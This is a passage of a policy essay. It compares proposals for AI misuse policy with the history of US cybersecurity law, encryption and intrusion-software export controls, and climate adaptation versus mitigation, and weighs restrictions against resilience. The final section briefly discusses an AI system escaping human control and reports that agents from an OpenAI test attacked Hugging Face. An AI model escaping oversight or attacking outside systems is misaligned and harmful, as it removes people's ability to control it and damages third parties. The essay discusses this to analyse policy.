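| Water-system inspections, 2023 | Water utilities and state inspectors | Three states and two utility associations | Withdrawn |
| Software liability, 2023 | Software makers | Industry opposition and lack of interest in Congress | Never became a bill |

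### The Cybersecurity Act of 2012

Senators Joe Lieberman, a Connecticut independent, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, first proposed binding standards. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, their original bill would have let the Department of Homeland Security decide which systems counted as critical infrastructure and make the owners meet security requirements. The Chamber of Commerce and other business groups objected, and on 19 July 2012 the senators introduced a much weaker version. WilmerHale's *Senate To Consider Compromise Cybersecurity Legislation* describes a council of federal agencies that would have worked with industry on voluntary practices. Companies that adopted them would have received benefits, such as protection from punitive damages after an attack.

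The Chamber also opposed the voluntary version, calling it a "springboard" to regulation. This fear was reasonable, because agencies that already regulated critical infrastructure could still turn the voluntary standards into binding rules under the revised bill (Next TV, *Senate Votes to Consider Cybersecurity Act of 2012*). Lieberman described the compromise as "carrots instead of sticks" and predicted that a future Congress would turn to coercion if the incentives failed (Federal News Network). The Chamber also objected to the bill's cost, quoting a security executive who thought it could make Sarbanes-Oxley, an accounting law notorious for its compliance costs, "seem inexpensive" (Power Magazine).

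The Senate voted 84–11 to debate the bill, but a week later only 52 senators voted to end the debate, eight short of the 60 needed (ZwillGen's *Cybersecurity Legislation Fails in the Senate* (2012)). A second attempt in November failed by 51 votes to 47, according to the Congressional Research Service (2012). In the Congressional Record, Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, put most of the blame on the Chamber of Commerce. But the parties were also fighting over procedure. Reid complained that Republicans had filed amendments on unrelated subjects such as financial regulation, while the Republican John McCain thought the bill could pass if Reid allowed votes on about five amendments (The Hill's *Senate votes down Lieberman, Collins Cybersecurity Act a second time*).

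The defeat fits prediction 1, since organised companies would have borne the cost of protecting a scattered public. It also shows that making a mandate voluntary does not always win over its opponents, who may expect a later government to make it compulsory. California's SB 53 met less resistance after similar cuts, probably because the largest companies it covered were already doing most of what it required.

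President Obama then acted without Congress, ordering NIST in February 2013 to write voluntary security practices with industry. Many companies adopted them, but the owner of a pipeline or power plant could ignore them unless some other rule applied.

### A law that protects companies

McCain's rival 2012 bill covered information sharing but set no security standards. Congress passed a similar law in December 2015, after the Senate approved its version 74 to 21. The Chamber supported the law. Its main opponents, privacy groups and some technology companies, including Apple, worried that people's personal data would end up with intelligence agencies.

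The law lets companies exchange signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website. After removing any personal information, a company can send the address to a government server, which passes it to other participants so their systems can block the site. In return, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the company is protected from antitrust claims and many other lawsuits over the sharing, and the information is exempt from public disclosure. Recent inspector-general reviews have not found that participants shared personal data in breach of the law.

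The law doesn't require companies to share warnings or act on them. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of warnings passing through the government's automated system had fallen by 93 percent in two years, partly because one large contributor had stopped taking part. Voluntary participation made the law easy to support but left the government with no way to stop that decline.

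Even a law with so many supporters can lapse. Congress had authorised it for ten years, and it ran out during the government shutdown of autumn 2025. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) gives the dates of both gaps:

- **1 October to 12 November 2025:** the first lapse ended when Congress extended the law to 30 January, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) told its clients.
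- **31 January to 3 February 2026:** the second ended when President Trump signed a spending law that extended the protections to 30 September and applied them retroactively (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*).

A stopgap funding bill in September then moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

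Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a longer renewal. He wants it to forbid federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, which he accuses the agency CISA of doing under Biden. This demand has little to do with sharing warnings about attacks. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, says Paul is confusing the agency with the law that has the same initials, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

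Renewal has far more supporters than opponents. A House committee approved it unanimously, and the administration's cyber officials want the law renewed without other changes. On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill, arguing that AI now finds and exploits flaws at "machine speed". The House version of the bill contains the extension but the Senate version does not (Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). This is strong evidence for prediction 3, because one committee chair has held up a resilience measure for more than a year although almost nobody objects to its purpose. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan, the next most senior Democrat on the committee, co-sponsored his ten-year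 extension.

The lapses seem to have done limited harm so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protections, so a permanent lapse could do more damage.

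### Mandates after Colonial Pipeline

In May 2021, criminals locked computers belonging to Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and drivers queued for petrol. Less than a year later, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to the Colonial attack and to the earlier SolarWinds attack, in which Russian spies entered government networks through a supplier's software.

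Consistent with prediction 5, the incident led to a mandate, whereas even voluntary standards had failed ten years earlier. However, the duty was milder than the one Lieberman and Collins first proposed. It is closest to oversight, because it requires companies to report attacks but not to have good defenses.

Congress also left the most contested details to CISA, including which companies and incidents to cover. In 2024 the agency proposed to cover about 316,000 organisations and estimated that together they would pay $1.4 billion over 11 years. This averages about $400 a year each, although companies that suffer an attack would pay much more than those that don't. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that many companies still asked for a narrower rule with less paperwork.

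CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and sent the final rule to the White House a year later. It was still there in late November 2026. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a law firm's note to clients, points out that companies can use this stage to ask White House officials for changes. Until the rule takes effect, CISA can require incident reports only from civilian federal agencies.

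The Transportation Security Administration moved much faster after the same attack. It already had power over pipeline security, and by July 2021 it had ordered pipeline companies to report incidents and adopt specific defences. Operators complained that the orders were too rigid, and a year later the agency made them more flexible but kept them in place. CISA has similar power over federal agencies, and in June 2026 it gave them as little as three days to patch the most dangerous flaws. An executive agency can therefore require stronger defences quickly if Congress has already given it clear authority.

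### Water systems and software makers

The Environmental Protection Agency had no such clear authority over the computers of water utilities, so it used its power over states' regular inspections of water systems and instructed states to add cybersecurity to them. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa argued in court that this was a new rule imposed without public consultation, and that small utilities could not afford the repairs it might lead to. A federal appeals court suspended the instruction in July 2023, and the agency later withdrew it.

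In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a device that controlled water pressure in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched to manual operation and the water kept flowing. Similar devices elsewhere still used the manufacturer's default password. A basic inspection might well have caught the weakness, although many small utilities would still have needed money and help to fix harder problems.

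Software liability would have moved some of these costs from the utility to its suppliers. The Biden administration's March 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed a law to stop software makers from using contracts to escape all responsibility for insecure products. The law would have shielded companies that followed good development practices. The administration discussed how this might work but never sent Congress a bill, and technology trade groups warned of endless litigation and slower innovation. In 2025 Trump cancelled a milder Biden plan to make the government's software suppliers submit detailed proof of secure development.

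In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million, but CrowdStrike replied that its contract capped its liability at less than $10 million. The update was a mistake rather than a security breach, but similar limits apply to many breaches. A law overriding them would expose software makers to much larger losses and concentrate the cost on them, much as a restriction would on AI developers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act shows that a legislature can still impose security duties on manufacturers.

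### Restricting encryption

Encryption turns a message into text that only someone with the right key can read. For much of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, and the police feared losing the ability to tap phones.

In practice, companies could usually export encryption products only if the keys were short. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in about eight days with spare computers. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values, far too many for anyone to try. Because of the export rules, Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad. Many Americans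 used the 40-bit version too, because the 128-bit one was a nuisance to get.

The Clinton administration's Clipper chip, announced in 1993, was meant to give phone calls strong encryption while still letting the police decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each keep half of a copy. With legal authority, officials could combine the halves and listen in. Phone makers did not have to use the chip, but the government hoped its own purchases would make it the standard.

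In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found that a user could block this access. The chip used a 16-bit code to check the data that identified its key, so a forger needed at most about 65,000 attempts to find false data that passed. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap. In a Time/CNN poll, 80 percent of Americans opposed the plan. Hardly anyone apart from the government bought the phones, and the administration abandoned the chip.

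The administration removed most export controls on encryption in January 2000. Software companies were losing sales to foreign rivals that offered strong encryption, and more than half of the House had sponsored a bill to relax the rules. A federal appeals court had also ruled that requiring a licence to publish encryption code violated free speech. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The controls harmed defenders for years after they were removed. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the weak "export-grade" encryption that old software still supported.

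### Restricting intrusion software

The controls on intrusion software had a more sympathetic aim. Western companies had sold hacking tools to governments that used them against dissidents and journalists. In 2013 the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on sensitive exports, agreed to require licences to export tools that create or run intrusion software.

The Commerce Department's draft rule of May 2015 was so broad that it also covered much ordinary security work. Researchers often have to write code that exploits a flaw to prove that the flaw is real. Under the draft, an American company that received such code might have needed a licence before sending it to its own engineers abroad, while attackers could already be using the flaw. Google estimated that it would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. The department received more than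 260 comments, nearly all critical, and dropped the draft.

In 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted work on reporting flaws and responding to attacks from their export controls, and in 2022 a much narrower version of the American rule took effect. Kapoor and Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives another example of a restriction that survived by becoming narrower. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

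The Fable directive of June 2026 had the same problem as the 2015 draft, because it cut off Anthropic's foreign engineers along with everyone else abroad. But a developer that runs a model on its own computers can choose who uses it, which is impossible with software that anyone can copy. Two weeks after the directive, the Commerce Department used this control to restore Mythos 5 to approved organisations. Open-weight models are much more like the encryption software of the 1990s, and a ban on them would be harder to confine to attackers.

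### Does this history favour resilience?

Kapoor and Narayanan use cybersecurity to argue that society can absorb dangerous new capabilities without restricting them. The internet brought worms that caused billions of dollars in damage, and people responded mainly with better software, faster patching, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws. They also point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. Fuzzers helped defenders at least as much as attackers because defenders knew their own systems better and could test them more thoroughly.

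The encryption disputes support this argument well. Strong encryption made online shopping and banking possible, and restricting it would have left honest users less safe. But encryption is primarily a defensive tool, so its history is weaker evidence about an AI model that can plan and carry out an attack. A fuzzer finds a flaw that a skilled person must then exploit, while Mythos could also do much of that person's work.

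Private companies also did most of the hardening that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. In early 2002, for example, Microsoft halted most work on new Windows features for weeks to look for security flaws, after worms had embarrassed it in front of its customers. This history is good evidence that hardening works, but much weaker evidence that governments will make it happen where companies have little reason to do it themselves.

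The essay acknowledges much of this. It describes a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, says government action might plausibly have reduced the harm, and counts schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems that are still poorly defended. In 2024 criminals entered Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of American medicine, through a login protected only by a password. Requiring a second proof of identity had been standard advice for years. The attack exposed data on about 190 million people and cost the company's owner around $3 billion that year.

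AI also leaves less time to close such gaps. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that AI's cyber capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure them and that security across society must improve quickly. AI can speed up finding flaws and writing patches, but a commentary in CyberScoop argues that the harder job is installing patches on fragile systems that have to run continuously. The main duty in the incident-reporting law has still not taken effect after 57 months. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese and open-weight models trail the American frontier by eight months, about a seventh of that time.

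Short restrictions on AI may be more useful than the 1990s controls on encryption, which tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners indefinitely and failed. When a company withholds a hacking model for six months, as Anthropic did with Mythos while its partners looked for software flaws, the restriction needs to work only until defenders have installed the patches. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access might help in the short run. How much it helps depends on whether hospitals and utilities can install patches in that time, and most of the measures that would have made them do so have not taken effect.

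## What does climate policy show, and does adaptation weaken support for mitigation?

Climate policy provides little evidence that governments abandon emissions cuts because they can rely on adaptation instead. In the United States, the same administration scaled back both mitigation and adaptation in 2025. Most experiments have also found that people who learn about adaptation remain as willing to cut emissions as before. It is harder to rule out that politicians and companies use adaptation as an excuse not to cut emissions.

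Cutting emissions, which climate specialists call mitigation, corresponds to prevention. Adaptation, such as building flood defences, corresponds to resilience. (Confusingly, American disaster officials use "mitigation" for flood defences too.)

### Who benefits from each kind of spending

Ferdi's *Climate finance for adaptation* notes that adaptation targets local impacts while mitigation has a global objective. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally no matter where it comes from, so every country gains when one cuts emissions, whereas a sea wall protects only the people behind it.

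Suppose that a country suffers 5 percent of the world's climate damage and has $10 billion to spend:

| Use of the $10 billion | Damage avoided worldwide | Damage avoided at home |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions, at home or abroad | $40 billion | $2 billion |
| Flood defences at home | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Flood defences abroad | $15 billion | None |

Emissions cuts do the most good, but a government that cared only about its own citizens would build defences at home. It would spend foreign aid on emissions cuts instead, because a cut abroad would still save it $2 billion, while a sea wall abroad would save it nothing.

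This extends prediction 2, that countries harden themselves before they restrain their own developers. Adaptation should be fairly secure where the people it protects also pay for it, and insecure where taxpayers elsewhere pay for it.

### Where the money goes

International aid fits the prediction. *‘The world is not ready’* (Global Issues, 2026) reports the UN Environment Programme's latest estimate that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. In 2024 they received $28.2 billion to $31.7 billion in international public finance for adaptation, roughly a tenth of that need and only about $1 billion more than in 2023. At the 2025 climate conference in Brazil, countries called for this finance to triple by 2035. Tripling it would cover only 20 to 29 percent of the need after inflation, and the estimate of need excludes what private companies will have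 to spend on their own adaptation.

Developing countries have long asked for a larger share of climate aid to go to adaptation. According to the OECD, adaptation's share of the climate finance that developed countries provide and mobilise rose from 17 percent in 2016 to 34 percent in 2020, then fell to around 25 percent in 2023 and 2024. Mitigation received nearly two-thirds.

Besides donors' self-interest, another possible reason is that mitigation attracts private money more easily. A solar farm can repay a loan by selling electricity, whereas a sea wall usually earns nothing. OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) reports that private finance mobilised for developing countries grew by a third in 2024, to $30.5 billion.

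The gap is even wider worldwide. Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* counted $1.78 trillion for mitigation in 2023 and about $65 billion for adaptation, a ratio of 27 to 1. The organization put mitigation finance at $1.9 trillion in 2024. Some adaptation spending is not counted, because a city that raises a road above flood level may record the cost as transport. But the gap exists mainly because investors have put a lot of money into renewable energy.

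These totals are poor evidence that governments prefer restricting emissions to defending against floods, because most of the mitigation money paid for things that people wanted to buy or expected to profit from. In AI, the profitable products are the ones that build resilience, since companies can sell security software to a hospital but nobody earns much from an unreleased model. A larger share of private money should therefore go to AI resilience than has gone to climate adaptation, at least for customers who can pay.

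### American resilience grants

The Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) programme had several political advantages. Congress laid the basis for it in 2018, during Trump's first term, by letting the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) set aside part of its disaster money for projects that reduce future damage. BRIC therefore didn't depend entirely on annual votes in Congress. Local governments were also eager for the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026), applicants asked for $15.7 billion over the first four rounds, more than three times what was available.

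FEMA announced in April 2025 that it was ending the programme. *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) describes the effect on Highlands, a New Jersey borough of about 5,000 people where Superstorm Sandy had left eight feet of water on the main street. Highlands was expecting $12 million, almost as much as its annual budget, towards a $16 million plan for storm drains, pumps, wetlands and a basin under a sports field. It hadn't received any of the money when FEMA called the programme "wasteful and ineffective". The mayor, Carolyn Broullon, began looking for ways to fund the plan piece by piece.

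Twenty states sued in July. FEMA's acting head then told the court that the agency had not ended the programme, "contrary to publicity otherwise". That publicity included FEMA's own press release. On 11 December, Judge Stearns declared the termination void (Stearns, *Summary Judgment Order*, 2025). The judge called FEMA's move an "unlawful Executive encroachment" on Congress's power over government spending (Bloomberg Government, *FEMA’s Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful*, 2025).

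The ruling did not require FEMA to award any particular grant, and FEMA gave no timetable for restoring the programme. The states went back to court, and in March 2026 the judge set deadlines. CBS News' *FEMA resumes disaster mitigation program following judge's order* reports that FEMA opened applications for $1 billion in funding less than three weeks later.

By the end of that month, FEMA had legally committed only about $1 billion of the $4.6 billion for the projects it had selected. It had committed 4 percent of the money from the most recent of the four rounds. Much of the delay came before the cancellation, since FEMA had committed only about half the money from the first round, for fiscal 2020. When a programme commits money slowly, the next administration can take more of it back. By contrast, four other agencies had committed most of their funds from two large Biden-era spending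 laws, according to the congressional spending watchdog (GAO 2026).

Other grant recipients have won in court without getting their money. In June 2026 a judge overturned the Environmental Protection Agency's decision to end a $2.8 billion environmental justice programme but did not require the agency to resume it (Dalban 2026, *Trump’s EPA Unlawfully Cancelled Environmental Justice Grants, Judge Rules*). In August an appeals court blocked the administration's mass freeze on Biden-era grants, but the ruling would not force agencies to pay them out (Guillén 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*).

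Politicians in both parties criticised BRIC's cancellation. Newswav's *Federal judge orders FEMA to restore billions in canceled disaster mitigation funding* quotes Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, who told the Senate that the programme "saves taxpayer dollars in the long-run". But the states that sued were Democratic-led, and most taxpayers would never have noticed whether Highlands got its pumps. BRIC's benefits were local and its funding was national, an arrangement that the theory predicts will be insecure.

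### Adaptation in Republican-led states

State governments that show little interest in cutting emissions have still paid to protect their own residents. In 2021 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, signed a law creating Resilient Florida, a programme for dealing with flooding and sea-level rise. It has awarded more than $1 billion in grants. Texas voters approved a flood infrastructure fund of almost $800 million in 2019. In 2023 Louisiana's Republican-controlled legislature unanimously approved a coastal plan that would cost $50 billion over 50 years.

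These states had strong reasons to act, because their residents had seen the floods. Money was sometimes easy to find too. Louisiana relied heavily on payments from BP and other companies for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Even so, local adaptation can have organised local opponents. In July 2025, Louisiana cancelled the largest project in its plan, a $3 billion scheme to rebuild wetlands with Mississippi River mud. Governor Jeff Landry objected to the cost and to the harm its fresh water would do to oyster and shrimp fisheries.

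Florida shows that a government can adapt to climate change without cutting emissions, but it doesn't show that the government would have cut them otherwise. The state is the best example of adaptation appearing to replace mitigation. In 2024 Governor DeSantis signed a law that removed most references to climate change from state statutes, while the Resilient Florida flood grants continued. But Florida had repealed its plans for carbon trading in 2012, nine years before the grant program existed.

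The Trump administration's record is better evidence that adaptation and mitigation are not rivals. The administration tried to end BRIC in the same year that it worked with Congress to cut clean-energy subsidies. A government that treated adaptation as a substitute for mitigation would have spent more on flood defences once it gave up on cutting emissions. Hostility to climate spending, or to federal spending generally, seems to have hurt both adaptation and mitigation.

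### Carbon prices and subsidies

A carbon price charges people or companies for each tonne they emit, while a clean-energy subsidy pays them to use cleaner energy. Both are mitigation policies, but the costs of a carbon price are much easier to see.

| Policy | Who visibly paid | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's carbon price | Large emitters, and households through their energy bills | Began in July 2012; repealed in July 2014 |
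| Canada's consumer carbon charge | Drivers and households, who also received rebates | Began in 2019; set to zero from April 2025 |
| Washington State's carbon market | Fuel suppliers and other large emitters, and drivers through petrol prices | Began in 2023; voters rejected repeal in 2024 |
| US Inflation Reduction Act subsidies | Taxpayers, mostly without noticing | Enacted in August 2022; Congress cut them in July 2025 |

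The US Congress has never enacted a national carbon price. The House passed an emissions-trading bill in 2009, by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. The Inflation Reduction Act, which relied on subsidies, passed in 2022 without any Republican votes.

Canada tried to make its consumer carbon charge popular by returning most of the revenue to households. In *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing*, Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) found that Canadians underestimated their rebates. Telling people the true amount did not increase support, and may have reduced it among Conservative voters. Prime Minister Mark Carney, who had long favoured carbon pricing, dropped the consumer charge before an election but kept a separate price for industry. This fits prediction 6, that people would rather charge whoever creates a risk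 than pay themselves.

Subsidies can create their own defenders, but in the United States this client politics saved only part of the energy tax credits. Much of the new investment went to Republican districts, and in August 2024 eighteen House Republicans asked Speaker Johnson not to repeal all the credits. The following year, most of the eighteen who were still in the House voted for the law that cut the credits. It ended the credits for electric cars within three months and gave wind and solar projects early deadlines, while credits for nuclear power and batteries lasted longer. The electric-car credits lasted only about three years, half as long as Canada's consumer carbon charge.

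Clean-energy subsidies were thus easier to get through Congress than a carbon price, but not clearly easier to keep. Carbon pricing is a reason to be cautious about current AI polls, in which the cost of safety standards seems to fall mainly on AI companies. A rule that made everyday AI tools noticeably worse or more expensive could lose support, as Canada's carbon charge did. But voters in Washington State kept their carbon market by about 62 percent to 38, so a policy with visible costs can keep public support.

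### Why climate advocates avoided adaptation

In the 1990s many environmentalists saw talk of adaptation as surrender. Al Gore's 1992 book *Earth in the Balance* called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness". Advocates of cutting emissions feared that adaptation would draw money and attention away from that work, and that rich countries would protect themselves and leave poor ones to suffer.

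The fear had some basis. In a 2012 talk, Rex Tillerson, then chief executive of the oil company ExxonMobil, called climate change an engineering problem with engineering solutions and said, "We have spent our entire existence adapting". An oil company benefits if the public accepts that argument, even if nobody builds sea walls.

Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007), in *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, argued that avoiding the subject had done harm. Past emissions had already made some warming unavoidable, and cuts would take decades to affect the climate. Treating adaptation only as a response to emissions also led governments to overlook more immediate dangers. In the Philippines, for instance, the sea was rising by 1–3 millimetres a year, but groundwater pumping, which emissions cuts would not address, was sinking the land by several centimetres a year or more.

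Gore later wrote in *The Future* (2013) that he had been wrong not to see the moral case for pursuing adaptation and mitigation together. By then poorer countries, which had done the least to cause climate change, were demanding help adapting to it, so adaptation was harder to dismiss as an excuse for polluters.

### Does learning about adaptation reduce support for cutting emissions?

Economists call it moral hazard when protection against a risk makes people less careful about it. If adaptation had this effect on public opinion, telling people about sea walls should reduce their support for cutting emissions. But hearing about a sea wall planned for their own town could also increase their support by making the danger seem real.

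Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014) found that considering local adaptation made people in New Zealand more willing to mitigate climate change. In the United States, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) found no evidence that learning about adaptation reduced support for mitigation.

Howell, Capstick and Whitmarsh (2016), in *Impacts of adaptation and responsibility framings on attitudes towards climate change mitigation*, randomly gave 800 people in Britain one of four texts, which covered either adaptation or mitigation and described either personal or government action. Overall, attitudes to mitigation did not differ between those who read about adaptation and those who read about mitigation. The adaptation texts seemed to engage people who had been less concerned about climate change, while the mitigation texts seemed to engage those who were already worried.

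The null result doesn't exclude a small effect. With about 400 people in each group, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, so it could easily miss a smaller one. Because both groups read about climate change, the study also could not test whether reading about adaptation raises or lowers support for mitigation compared with reading nothing.

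One related experiment used real money, which gives stronger evidence than stated attitudes. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) told some of their more than 650 participants in Germany about a plan to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Those participants then did more to reduce emissions than people who had not heard of the plan, apparently because it frightened them. Ordinary adaptation, such as building a sea wall, frightens few people, so it might not have this effect.

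The strongest contrary result concerns nudges rather than adaptation. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Support for a carbon tax fell when participants could also choose a nudge that enrolled households in green electricity unless they opted out. The researchers thought the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. When they explained how little the nudge would achieve, offering it no longer reduced support for the tax.

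These findings are compatible. People may take a danger more seriously when they learn that it requires expensive defences, while a solution that seems painless makes an expensive one look unnecessary. For AI, a promise that chatbots will simply patch the world's software is more likely to weaken support for restrictions than an honest account of what it takes to secure 5,000 hospitals.

All these studies measured people's responses soon after they had read something, so none could test how people respond after living behind a sea wall for years. Geographers have long observed that levees encourage people to build on flood plains, which makes the eventual flood more expensive. Companies might similarly deploy riskier AI systems once they believe that customers are well defended.

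### Is AI resilience an excuse for delay?

The case that hardening would weaken support for restrictions on AI rests more on politicians and companies than on voters. AI developers have the same incentive to promote adaptation that Tillerson had. Legislators have little time, and a member who has voted for a hardening bill can claim to have dealt with AI. Some advocates want hardening to relieve pressure for restrictions, as the Centre for Future Generations does in Europe.

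There are few signs that resilience measures have weakened support for AI restrictions in the United States. Most AI hardening bills stalled along with the restrictions, so they are unlikely to have satisfied demand for action. In the clearest case of substitution, oversight replaced prevention when California adopted SB 53's reporting duties instead of SB 1047's release ban. A weak transparency law may therefore be more likely to displace restrictions than a resilience measure such as vaccine stockpiling.

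AI resilience also differs from climate adaptation in who benefits. Securing one hospital has local benefits, as building a sea wall does. But fixing a flaw in software used worldwide, or detecting a new virus before it spreads, benefits every country, including rivals. These global measures have the same free-rider problem as emissions cuts, so governments may neglect them even while they protect their own networks.

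### Buying time to adapt

Helen Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer combines the two approaches. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that proposes keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into models.

Toner is open to each of these measures but thinks it is a mistake to try to stop a capability from ever spreading. Because costs fall so quickly, a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of soil. Controls would become more invasive and less effective every year.

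Society should instead prepare for a new capability during the buffer before it becomes widely available. Limited restrictions, such as delaying the open release of new models, can lengthen this buffer by postponing the date when everyone has the capability. Better forecasts and tests can also lengthen it by showing officials earlier what is coming, so that they start preparing sooner.

Delay and defence each make the other more valuable. For example, if defenders can secure 4 percent of vulnerable systems each month, an eight-month buffer lets them secure 32 percent, and another year of delay would raise this to 80 percent. If defenders do no work in that time, the delay only postpones the attacks.

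Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress reach a similar position, arguing that better resilience could raise the level of AI capability at which slowing development becomes necessary. They suggest that if critical software had been highly secure at the start of 2026, and experts had been able to patch new flaws quickly, the government might not have restricted Anthropic's Fable model. This example is speculative, since officials also distrusted the company's safeguards, but they are right that restrictions are most useful while defences are incomplete and become less necessary as defences improve.

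Fist and colleagues' plan for slowing down would also free resources for resilience. If AI-led research passed a danger threshold, companies would move staff and computing power away from the riskiest work and towards defence, safety research and wider use of existing models. Fist and colleagues also want to extend the American lead over China from about eight months to more than two years, partly to buy time for resilience. They would do this through prevention measures, by tightening chip controls, protecting model weights from theft and stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. An industry estimate suggests that the last of these would add about seven months by itself. A longer lead would do little to protect hospitals, however, if American companies published the weights of equally capable models.

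Toner suspects that much of the dispute rests on a misunderstanding. When pressed, many people who call for nonproliferation say they want a delay of a year or two and time for defenders to prepare, which is close to Toner's own view. But their public arguments can sound like a demand for permanent surveillance. Advocates would be harder to accuse of surrender or overreach if they specified how long a restriction should last and what defenders should finish in that time.

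### When a buffer is not enough

Toner acknowledges that this strategy might fail. Hospitals and power companies may be too hard to secure in time, or someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Very fast progress could also bring several new threats at once, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double about every five months. At that rate, those capabilities would triple during an eight-month buffer, so defenders who had prepared for the original threat would face a much stronger one.

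The argument also covers only misuse by people. Societies have long experience of adapting to new weapons and tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than people. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI system that escaped human control. Such a system could be dangerous as soon as a developer built it, before the capability had spread. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test at OpenAI. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped them, but a buffer based on how long others take to get the same model would have given the company no warning.
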